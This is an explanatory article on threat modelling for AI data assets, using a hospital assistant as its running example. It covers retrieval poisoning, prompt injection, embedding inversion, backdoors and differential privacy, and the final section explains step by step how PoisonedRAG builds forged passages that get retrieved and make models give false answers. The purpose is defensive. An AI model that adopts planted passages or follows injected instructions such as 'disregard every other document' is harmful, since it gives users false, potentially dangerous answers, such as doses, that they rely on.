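# Threat modelling for sensitive AI data: retrieval poisoning, embedding inversion and attacks on training data

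## What data does an AI system hold, and what can an attacker do to it?

Threat modelling means writing down who might attack a system, by what route, with what effect, and what would stop them. For AI systems, much of that work concerns data. A hospital's assistant, for example, may search a library of clinical documents and keep numerical encodings of those documents in a database. It may run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a given text and so answer questions. The hospital's supplier may have trained that model further on past cases. Each of these bodies of data can leak, and an attacker who adds to one can change the answers doctors get.

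In security, an asset is anything of value that an organisation owns. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, classify trained models and their parameters as data-level assets, along with datasets. This makes sense because a model can retain parts of the text it learned from. An AI data asset is therefore a body of data that an AI system learns from, searches or stores, together with its copies.

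### One document on its way to an answer

Suppose a hospital pharmacist writes a memo that lowers the maximum daily dose of a drug and explains that a named patient reacted badly. The memo contains a dose limit that must stay correct and patient information that must stay private.

The hospital's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it fetches relevant passages and gives them to a language model to answer a question. Facebook's AI researchers introduced the method in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). It caught on because it is cheap and its information is easy to keep current. The hospital can give the model new information by filing a document, without any retraining.

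The pharmacist saves the memo in a shared folder, and the assistant's software collects it from there. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) splits the pipeline into eleven modules and draws a trust boundary at collection, because documents from outside can enter there. The cleaning and indexing that follow are internal.

Next, a program cuts the text into chunks, often a few paragraphs each. Large chunks obscure the point of a passage and small ones separate sentences from their context, so engineers look for a size in between. The chunks from all the documents form the retrieval corpus, the collection of passages the system searches. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that encodes its meaning. The system stores these lists, also called vectors, in a vector index, a database that can find the ones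 nearest to a query.

When a doctor asks about the drug, the same embedding model encodes the question, and the index returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest. Large indexes use approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons but occasionally misses a close match. Many systems also run a keyword search to catch exact names and numbers. A slower, more accurate model can then re-rank the candidates. Sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fetches 200 candidates and by default keeps eight passages. The software combines the selected passages with the question and the developer's standing instructions to form the prompt, the text from which the language model writes its answer.

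### How the index decides what is close

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(q, a) = (q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + …) / (‖q‖ ‖a‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the doctor's question has the embedding (4, 3). The chunk with the new dose limit has (3, 4), the chunk about the patient's reaction has (0, 5), and a chunk from the car-park rules has (−3, 4). All four vectors have length 5.

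- Dose limit: (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96
- Patient's reaction: (4×0 + 3×5) / 25 = 0.60
- Car park: (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0

A system that passes the top two chunks to the model would send the dose limit and the patient's reaction. Suppose an attacker adds a forged chunk with the embedding (8, 6). This embedding points in the same direction as the question's, so the chunk scores 1 and ranks first. The embedding's greater length doesn't affect the score. The dose limit falls to second, and the system no longer sends the patient's reaction.

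This calculation does not check whether a chunk is true, who wrote it, or whether the person asking may see it, so those checks must happen elsewhere. The vectors also need protection. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) deals with RAG on small offline devices. Computing embeddings on these devices is slow (a pack of 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5), so suppliers commonly ship precomputed vectors with the text. Anyone who can alter those vectors in transit can change what the device retrieves without changing the text, and a check on the text alone would still pass.

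### The data behind the model

The language model at the end of the pipeline is typically trained in a sequence of stages, each with its own kind of data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Pretraining comes first and uses enormous amounts of raw text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more likely. The model learns language and most of its general knowledge this way. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a 520-billion-parameter model needs 11 trillion tokens. That is too much text for any staff to read, and outsiders control many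 of the sites it comes from.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a request and an ideal response. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but it now learns what tone and format to use, what specialist knowledge to apply, and when to decline. An organisation's own records are most likely to enter a model at this stage. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on past cases, the weights will store those cases, at least in part.

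Human preference data affect the language model less directly. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A bad comparison therefore has to distort the reward model before it can affect what users see. But developers often collect comparisons from many people, each of whom can write to the dataset.

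*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, recommends digitally signing the data for all the later stages, including human feedback. A signature shows who approved a dataset and whether it has changed since, but not whether the examples were good at the time.

### Five attacks and three properties

Security engineers sort harms by the property an attacker breaks. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can learn what the data contain. Integrity means that data and answers are free of unauthorised changes. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable service. NIST's taxonomy puts confidentiality under "privacy", as is common in machine learning.

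| Attack | What the attacker does | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval poisoning | Places content in a retrieval corpus so that the system fetches it and changes its answers | Integrity; availability if the aim is to make the system refuse |
| Training-data poisoning | Places examples in a training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants | Integrity; availability if the aim is to make the model useless |
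| Embedding inversion | Reconstructs a text, or facts about it, from its embedding | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Decides whether a given record is in a training set or retrieval corpus | Confidentiality |
| Extraction | Gets the system to output text from its training data or corpus that the asker should not see | Confidentiality |

The attacks also differ in the access they require. Both kinds of poisoning require a way to add data. Embedding inversion requires the vectors, so the attacker must gain access to the index or a copy of it. For membership inference and extraction, the ability to query the system as an ordinary user can be enough.

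Membership inference can reveal a person's diagnosis, even though it may look like the mildest of the five attacks. The attacker learns only whether the person's record is in the dataset, but if the dataset is a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone whose record is in it has that disease.

Some attacks fit more than one category. An attacker can poison training data to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If that behaviour is reciting retrieved documents, an attack that began by breaching the integrity of the training data also breaches the confidentiality of those documents.

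### False content and planted instructions

Prompt injection plants instructions for the model, rather than the false or harmful content used in poisoning. It is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks all reach a language model as text, with no hard barrier between the parts it may obey and the rest. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as if it were a command. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions sit in a document that the system fetches, and the victim is often the user who asked an innocent question.

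A forged version of the memo that doubles the permitted dose is only poisoning. It contains no instruction, and a model that works exactly as its developers intended will repeat the false figure. A version with the correct dose and a hidden instruction to send readers to a certain website is only injection. An attacker can also combine the two by giving a false dose and instructing the model to disregard every other document on the drug, so that no other source competes with the false figure.

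Researchers disagree on how to classify such hybrids. Vassilev and colleagues put the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base under indirect prompt injection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each attack by the first point at which the attacker intervenes, so a planted document counts as poisoning even when it contains a command. By that rule, 42 of the 64 attack papers reviewed are chiefly about poisoning and only one is chiefly about exploiting the retrieved text.

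Defenders need different checks for hidden instructions and false facts, which matters more to them than how the two attacks are classified. A filter that detects instructions will miss a forged dose, and checking the figures in a memo against a trusted source will not expose a hidden command. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about general language-model defences, which can limit the damage once a bad passage has reached the model but do not keep it out of the corpus. A threat model should therefore list the two attacks separately, even when one upload could deliver both.

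### What remains after deletion

Suppose the hospital notices that the memo names a patient, and the pharmacist deletes it from the shared folder. The memo's chunks and their vectors are still in the corpus, and the keyword index still lists the patient's surname. The assistant will keep retrieving the passage until someone removes it from the corpus and the index too. The name may also be in the logs and, if the software caches answers, in the cache.

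Some pipelines produce more copies of their data than their owners might expect. In one mode of *RAVEN* (2026), a system for analysing memory flaws in software, a language model writes 50 to 100 tokens of explanatory context for every chunk before the system embeds it. In another mode, the system generates three to five hypothetical questions per chunk and matches users' questions against those. A memo of eight chunks would yield 24 to 40 such questions, and a single question about why a particular patient reacted to a particular drug would reveal that the reaction happened.

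All of these are derived assets, data that a system computes from another asset. The NSA advises that one kind, the output of an AI system, should generally carry the same classification as its input. The cautious course is to extend this rule to vectors, because embedding inversion works on them even though they look like noise to anyone who opens the database.

Data is hardest to remove from model weights, because there is no row to delete. If the supplier fine-tuned on the memo, the clean way to remove it is to retrain the model without it, either from scratch or from a version saved before the memo came in. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to cancel the memo's influence. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers have extracted supposedly forgotten data from models adjusted this way.

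### Differential privacy

One can also limit in advance how much a model takes from any single record. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals. In words: whether or not the record is in the dataset, every possible result of the computation must be almost equally likely. As a formula, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

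Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training run and its result is the finished model. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how far apart the two probabilities may be, and a smaller ε is stricter. According to *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025), ε is usually between 0.5 and 8 in work on language. The probabilities may differ by a factor of about 1.6 when ε is 0.5 and by a factor of nearly 3,000 when it is 8.

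The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the first limit fails. Researchers often set it near one divided by the number of records. This is looser than it sounds, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would meet that standard.

To train a model this way, developers clip the adjustment that each example can make to the weights, then add random noise (*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, 2026). Google's one-billion-parameter model VaultGemma is a full-scale example. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

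The choice of record matters a great deal when the same information appears in several sequences. The guarantee covers the patient's case if it appears in one sequence, but if it appears in five, the guarantee for the five together weakens to ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000, and δ grows more than ten-thousandfold. Sinha and McKenna say that the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They also prompted it with the openings of training passages and found no detectable memorisation, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

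Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of correct claims in its output. On articles about AI, the share was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so training at the stricter setting brought no measurable gain. This is a serious drawback for a hospital that wants a model to learn its dosing rules. Private training also doesn't protect the memo in the retrieval corpus, because the system copies the passage into the prompt word for word.

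## Which data assets need a deep threat model, and what should it contain?

The pharmacist's memo may now exist in a shared folder, a retrieval corpus, a vector index, several logs and a model's weights, and the hospital holds thousands of other documents. A security team can't study every copy in depth, but it can sort its AI data assets into tiers by the harm an attack could do. It can then write per-asset threat models, each covering a single asset in full, for the top tier only.

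### Sorting assets into tiers

The team first rates the harm if outsiders read the asset and, separately, the harm if someone corrupts it, because the two often differ. Suppose the assistant searches the national drug guidelines. They are public, so a leak would harm nobody, and a scheme that considered only confidentiality would put them in the lowest tier. But if an attacker changes a maximum dose in the hospital's copy, a patient may get too much of the drug, so the guidelines belong in a high tier for integrity.

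Three other considerations can raise a rating. One is how many people and programs can write to the asset. If the software collects attachments from a shared mailbox as well as memos from twelve pharmacists, anyone who knows the mailbox's address can add to the corpus. Another is whether the hospital could undo the damage. It can restore last week's corpus in minutes, but it can't take back the doses that doctors prescribed in the meantime or make disclosed data secret again. The last is whether the law imposes duties on whoever holds the data.

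Harm should count for more than likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against multiplying the two, as risk managers often do, for systems with very many users, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft uses impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response. A hospital assistant answers far fewer questions, but its attackers choose when to strike, so years without an incident are weak evidence that an attack is unlikely. An asset that many people can edit should therefore move to a higher tier only if corrupting it would do real harm. The car-park rules, for example, stay in a low tier even if every employee can edit them.

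A hospital might end up with ratings like these:

| Asset | Secrecy | Integrity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public drug guidelines | Low | High | A false dose can injure a patient before anyone notices |
| Pharmacists' memos | High | High | They contain both patient details and dose limits |
| Vector index of the memos and guidelines | High | High | It encodes the memos and determines which passages doctors' questions retrieve |
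| Past cases for fine-tuning | High | High | They are health records, and removing one from a model means retraining |
| Log of doctors' questions | High | Medium | Questions name patients, but the assistant doesn't search the log |
| Car-park rules | Low | Low | An error costs someone a parking fine |

### What derived assets inherit

A derived asset should start in the secrecy tier of its most sensitive source. The hospital can lower the tier if it has evidence that nobody can recover the sensitive content. A count of the memos each department filed last year would probably qualify, but a vector index wouldn't, because embedding inversion can recover text from it.

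The NSA's rule that outputs should generally take the classification of the input is one case of this. In a RAG system, though, what counts as "input" is unclear. If it means the whole corpus, an answer about visiting hours gets the same classification as a patient's record, and staff will soon ignore the label. If it means the question and the retrieved passages, software can label each answer, provided that every chunk keeps the label of its document. The narrower reading is more practical, but it misses anything the model memorised during fine-tuning.

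European data protection law raises the same issue for trained models. The law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), on which the EU's national data protection authorities sit, told those authorities to assess such claims case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

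The law firm William Fry reads the direct-extraction condition as covering membership inference and inversion attacks. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises organisations to create a procedure and template for recording both likelihoods. A hospital that wants to call its fine-tuned model anonymous therefore needs test results. The EDPB describes the permitted likelihood as "insignificant" rather than giving a number. Even if 300 independent extraction attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n. A more skilled attacker might also succeed where the testers failed.

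The integrity a data source needs depends on how its data is used. A pharmacy's informal list of drug abbreviations may be unimportant while only pharmacists consult it. Once an AI assistant uses the list to interpret doses, an error in it can harm patients, so the list needs the same integrity tier as the answers that depend on it.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The cybersecurity provision of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and confidentiality attacks. The article describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training set and doesn't mention retrieval corpora. But it also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which seems to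 cover an outsider's forged memo. An employee with permission to file memos may fall outside that wording, so a threat model based only on the legal text could miss insiders.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review gives employment and credit assessment as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A hospital assistant would come under the later date if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities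 must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also links Article 15 to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. A system that meets that law's relevant conditions will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This saves manufacturers a second assessment, but a hospital learns little from it about the safety of a particular corpus.

In the United States, NSA guidance advises organisations that use AI to do threat modelling at the planning and design stage and to assess risks throughout operation. It also advises buyers of outside datasets and models to strongly consider requiring formal certification that these are free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this protection, because a supplier that has never checked its data can honestly sign the certification.

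NIST is preparing more detailed guidance. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", although it still covers ordinary AI systems. The comment period closed in January 2026 and NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but it is still reviewing comments and has not published a final text.

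### An asset-centric method

A team can use tiers to decide where to look, but not to identify which attacks to expect. *Threat Modeling for AI*, an Intel paper by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes that the team record what an attacker could do to each asset, then compare the result with what each known attack requires.

The method has eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, output details (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, validation or monitoring results, and hyperparameters (settings such as how fast a model learns). Validation results are included because an attacker can use them to find where the model is weak. A retrieval corpus and its embeddings both count as datasets. For a high-tier corpus, it is better to list them separately because different people may have access to the text and the embeddings.

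For each asset, the method describes an attacker's access with nine capabilities. There are four of reading, four of writing and one of withholding:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy the archive of past cases |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Open one ward's memos |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system uses it | Work out from answers which drugs the memos cover |
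| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Count searches of the index |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part | Rewrite any guideline from an administrator's account |
| Make limited changes | Change some of it, or change it under constraints | Alter one ward's memos without attracting notice |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Change a model's behaviour through its training data |
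| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | Email a document to the shared mailbox |
| Withhold | Prevent access | Delete the index |

Some capabilities imply weaker ones. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes can also inspect the asset, make limited changes, contribute to it, and withhold it by deleting it. An attacker who can inspect the asset can also inspect it partially and indirectly, but this doesn't imply any ability to write. Contributors can influence and indirectly inspect only their own data. These rules are deliberately cautious. Some systems, for example, let a user overwrite a file without reading it, and the team can then strike out the implied capability and note why. No capability implies monitoring, so the team must assess it separately.

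An attacker's capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to the next. For example, an attacker who controls one of a dataset's two sources can only contribute to the dataset, and one who can change the dataset arbitrarily can only influence the model trained on it. During training and validation, programs only need to read the dataset, so a team can remove their write access with little effort. This stops an attacker who takes over a training program from permanently altering the source data.

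When an asset comes from an outside supplier, the team can't inspect the systems that produced it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask the team to write down its assumptions in the same nine terms and justify them with provenance records, the supplier's reputation or how much public scrutiny the asset has had. Reputation is the weakest of these justifications, because a well-run company can still collect poisoned data from the web.

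### Why "contribute" is enough for a backdoor

The paper's main example is an advertising platform that uses an image classifier to reject racist and extremist ads. An attacker who wants to run a banned ad chooses a trigger, such as a faint visual pattern, and gets images containing it into the training set with the label "benign". The classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless ad. The attacker then lays the pattern over the banned ad and submits it.

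An attacker can get the trigger into the training data in several ways. They could add it to images in a public dataset that the platform uses, or break into the platform's collection or storage systems. Either way, they can make only limited changes, because the altered images must look normal. They could make arbitrary changes by compromising the software library that crops or distorts images just before training, because developers rarely save or check the temporary copies it produces. They could also submit their own normal-looking images to a system that collects training data. This requires no break-in and no view of anyone else's data, so at minimum the attacker only needs to be able to add to the training set.

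The attacker also needs limited control over the classifier's inputs to add the trigger to the ad. Someone who poisons the training set but can't buy ad space gains nothing. The platform can block either the poisoning or the trigger. It can instead have a second model check the classifier's decisions, which may be cheaper than retraining.

The matching rule can be stated exactly. Let F be the attacker's footprint, a set of pairs that each name an asset and a capability the attacker could have over it. Let R be the attack's requirements in the same form. The attack is in scope if

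for every (a, r) in R, there is some (a, c) in F such that c = r or c implies r.

Suppose the hospital's supplier fine-tunes the assistant on past cases, and a clinic secretary can file case summaries and ask the assistant questions. The secretary's footprint is {(training set, contribute), (inputs, make arbitrary changes)}. The backdoor requires {(training set, contribute), (inputs, make limited changes)}. The secretary meets the first requirement exactly and the second because anyone who can make arbitrary changes can also make limited ones, so the attack is in scope. A review limited to who could read or edit existing cases would have missed the secretary, who contributes new ones.

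The same notation works for other attacks: retrieval poisoning requires (corpus, contribute), for example, and embedding inversion requires (vectors, partially inspect).

The published algorithm checks each requirement against every capability in the footprint, regardless of who holds it. A team should therefore keep a separate footprint for each kind of attacker, as the paper recommends where their access differs, and add one for any attackers who might plausibly work together. If a single footprint combines a pharmacist's write access with an engineer's read access, an attack that needs both will look as if either person could carry it out alone.

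### A thin test on a RAG system

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also apply the method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for company assistants. It collects documents, email, chat and technical databases, stores their embeddings in a vector database, and filters text before building the prompt and after the model answers. The case study lists seven assets, as well as possible weaknesses in the gateway, filters and vector database. It concludes that skilful prompts could get past the filters, and that defenders should concentrate there.

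This part of the paper is much less careful than the method itself. It replaces the nine capabilities with broad labels such as "read", "write" and "execute", doesn't work through the matching for poisoning, and reports no tests. Its summary of the threats to source documents lists reading and writing but not contributing, even though email is one of the sources. If the system indexes incoming mail, anyone who can email the company can contribute to the corpus. Applying the full method would have revealed this route, which may matter more than the filters.

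### What attack-first catalogues add

Other approaches begin with attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE, arranges attackers' techniques by the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. It includes real-world observations, research findings and demonstrations by red teams (testers who play the attacker), according to *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022). These examples are its main strength, because a team can see how someone carried out an attack and plan a test around it. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a much shorter list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list is quick to use and gives developers and security staff a shared vocabulary.

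Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) point out in *STRIDE-AI* that neither catalogue describes how to carry out an assessment. A team that works from attacks must also recheck its system for each new attack, and may be unable to inspect a supplier's systems to check whether a given step would work. The workload can be large. An analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which Mauri and Damiani describe, lists 78 risks for a generic machine-learning system.

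STRIDE, which began at Microsoft, sorts threats to ordinary software into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Two different adaptations share the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani's version is asset-centred and borrows failure mode and effects analysis from engineering. The team lists what each asset is supposed to do, then how it could fail and who would suffer, before considering threats. This catches accidental failures as well as attacks, but it requires input from both the asset's owners and security analysts.

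Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's version is closer to a catalogue. It gives each STRIDE category an AI counterpart: tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and repudiation becomes the loss of records that trace an output to its source. The categories are easy to remember and prompt people to consider threats they might overlook. But they are broad, and "tampering" covers both an administrator who can rewrite the corpus and a stranger who can only add a document to it by email.

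The evidence for the newer STRIDE-AI comes from one sandboxed RAG chatbot, which the researchers attacked with 50 prompts, three times each. After they cleaned retrieved documents and marked them as separate from the instructions, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% overall, and from 75% to 10% for attacks through retrieved documents alone. These figures measure the two defences rather than the framework that led to them, since no second team assessed the same chatbot by another method. The paper also doesn't report a retest by an adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and designs prompts to get around them.

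The Intel method lets a team reuse its work. When researchers publish a new attack, the team compares the attack's requirements with the footprints it already has. Security staff who know little about AI can also help, for example by identifying who has write access to a database. But the method can only match attacks that someone has described, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were still building their library of attacks when they wrote. They call the two approaches complementary. For a high-tier asset, it makes sense to work out the footprints first and then go through ATLAS and OWASP's list to find attacks the team has missed.

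### The per-asset record

A useful record has to hold the inputs to this analysis, its results and the reasons for them. Thirteen fields are enough:

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Value | The secrecy and integrity tiers, the worst plausible harm of each kind, and any legal duties |
| Owner | One named person who approves changes and answers for the asset |
| Copies | Backups, logs, caches, vectors, summaries and any models trained on the asset |
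| Writers | Every person, program and outside source that can add or change data |
| Readers | Everyone who can see the data directly or through a system's answers |
| Suppliers | Outside providers of data, models or hosting, with the assumptions about each |
| Attackers | Each kind of attacker and the capabilities they have or could gain |
| Routes | The steps of each attack in scope, and the reason for excluding any others |
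| Evidence | Where anyone has shown the attack to work, and under what conditions |
| Controls | What prevents, detects or limits the attack on each route |
| Tests | Who last tried to defeat the controls, how, and with what result |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong, and who has accepted it |
| Review events | Changes that require the team to reopen the record |

The value, copies, writers and readers fields determine most of the others, so the team should fill them in by examining the running system. A design document written before someone connected the mailbox may list twelve pharmacists as the only writers. Mauri and Damiani's questions help here, such as what the asset must not do and what has gone wrong with it in the past.

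The routes field should include attacks that the team has excluded. The Intel algorithm requires a justification for each of these, which is worth recording because circumstances can change. For example, if the hospital excluded embedding inversion because only two engineers could read the index, that reason is no longer valid once a contractor receives a copy.

The team should record under evidence whether the attack occurred on its own system, on a similar product or in a laboratory. A laboratory success rate may come from a test that used a corpus of a few hundred passages or an attacker who knew the exact question in advance. It shows that the attack is possible, but the rate in the hospital could be quite different.

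Controls and tests have separate fields because a control may not work as planned. For example, if the control is a digital signature on the training set, the test could be to submit an altered file and see whether the training program rejects it. The remaining-risk field should then list what the signature cannot catch, such as a false case summary that an authorised person signed.

A change in access to the asset or in its use should trigger a review of its threat model. Reopening the record for every new document would be pointless, since the corpus may gain fifty a day. Connecting a mailbox should trigger a review, because strangers can then add content to the corpus. So should a new supplier, a new embedding model, a decision to fine-tune on the asset, or an incident. New research can be just as important a reason for review. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that researchers often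 publish versions of known attacks that work for attackers with weaker capabilities. An attack that the hospital excluded last year because it required reading the corpus may now require only adding a document to it.

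## How does an attacker poison a retrieval corpus?

Suppose an attacker emails the hospital's shared mailbox a forged memo that doubles a drug's maximum daily dose, and the assistant's software adds it to the corpus. The memo has no effect until a doctor asks about the drug. The attack then works only if the forged passage ranks among the top k passages, where k is the number the system gives the language model, and the model uses the forged dose instead of the genuine one.

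### The two conditions as probabilities

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the first attack of this kind on RAG, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The chance that the attack works is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts adoption only when the answer supports the false claim and doesn't also support the true one. The product also assumes that the model wouldn't give the false answer without seeing the passage, which is nearly true if the attacker picks an answer nobody would expect.

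Suppose k is 5 and doctors ask about the dose in three ways. For each wording, the forged passage is retrieved if it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine passage.

| How doctors ask | Share of questions | Forged passage's similarity | Fifth-best genuine passage's similarity | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximum daily dose", with the drug's name | 50% | 0.91 | 0.78 | Yes |
| "How much can I give", with the drug's name | 30% | 0.82 | 0.77 | Yes |
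| Brand name and the patient's weight | 20% | 0.69 | 0.74 | No |

P(retrieved) is therefore 0.8. We can borrow the other factor from a test by Zou and colleagues, in which the model gave the false answer 48% of the time when exactly one of the five passages was poisoned. The attack on the hospital would then succeed on 0.8 × 0.48, or about 38%, of questions.

The attacker can improve either factor. A forgery that also matched the third wording would succeed 48% of the time. One that kept the same ranking but led the model to give the attacker's answer in 80% of cases would succeed 64% of the time.

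Adding more forgeries also raises the attacker's success rate. In the same test, the model gave the false answer 76% of the time with two poisoned passages among the five, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five. If two forged memos ranked in the top five for the first two wordings, the attack would succeed on 0.8 × 0.76, or 61%, of questions, even though three of the five passages were genuine.

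### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

Each PoisonedRAG passage has two parts joined end to end. One part gets the passage retrieved and the other supplies the false answer.

The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then has a language model write about 30 words that support that answer. To test this text, the attacker gives it to a model as the only context and asks the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates a new text and tries again, up to 50 times. On average, it took between one and three attempts to produce a text that worked.

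The retrieval part depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the embedding model, this part is the question itself, because no other text is more similar to the question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the embedding model's weights, so a program starts with the question and swaps words to bring the whole passage's embedding closer to the question's. This takes about 26 seconds per passage and leaves the opening garbled.

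Zou and colleagues also tested each part separately. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the question alone nearly always ranked in the top five but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The answer text alone produced it only 69% of the time, because about half of those passages didn't rank in the top five. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts, the answer text alone succeeded every time. HotpotQA questions tend to name several people or places, and a text that answers one probably repeats enough of those names to rank well.

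### The 97% result

The main test used 100 questions from each of three public benchmarks. For each question, the attacker added five passages to the corpus and the system retrieved five. The embedding model was Contriever and the language model was Google's PaLM 2.

| Benchmark | Source of the corpus | Genuine passages | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
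| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | Web pages found through Bing | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

Five passages are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus. A large corpus gives little protection because a forged passage competes only with the few genuine passages close to the question. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, it still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions sample.

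Access to the embedding model made almost no difference, so keeping its choice of model secret would do little to protect a hospital from this attack. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping words slightly damages the passage's meaning, and that an intact question at the start may help persuade the language model.

Staff would also struggle to notice the attack by testing the assistant. Across 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, passages from the black-box attack appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

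The scoring was somewhat generous, because a program counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. It counted one response in which GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions answers by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2. The generous scoring therefore does not explain the high success rates.

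### What the test assumes

The most important assumption is that the attacker knows the question in advance, though knowing its exact wording matters less. After planting the passages, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question, and black-box success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. An attacker who wants to corrupt a drug's dose limit can guess that doctors will ask for the maximum dose, but would find it much harder to guess what a lawyer will ask about a particular contract.

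The attacker must also be able to add documents to the corpus and, for the white-box attack, inspect the embedding model. The attacker never reads the corpus or queries the hospital's model. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia, publishing a website that the system collects, or having an insider file the documents. These routes are plausible, but the researchers put their passages straight into the test corpus, so they didn't measure how often such a document would get in.

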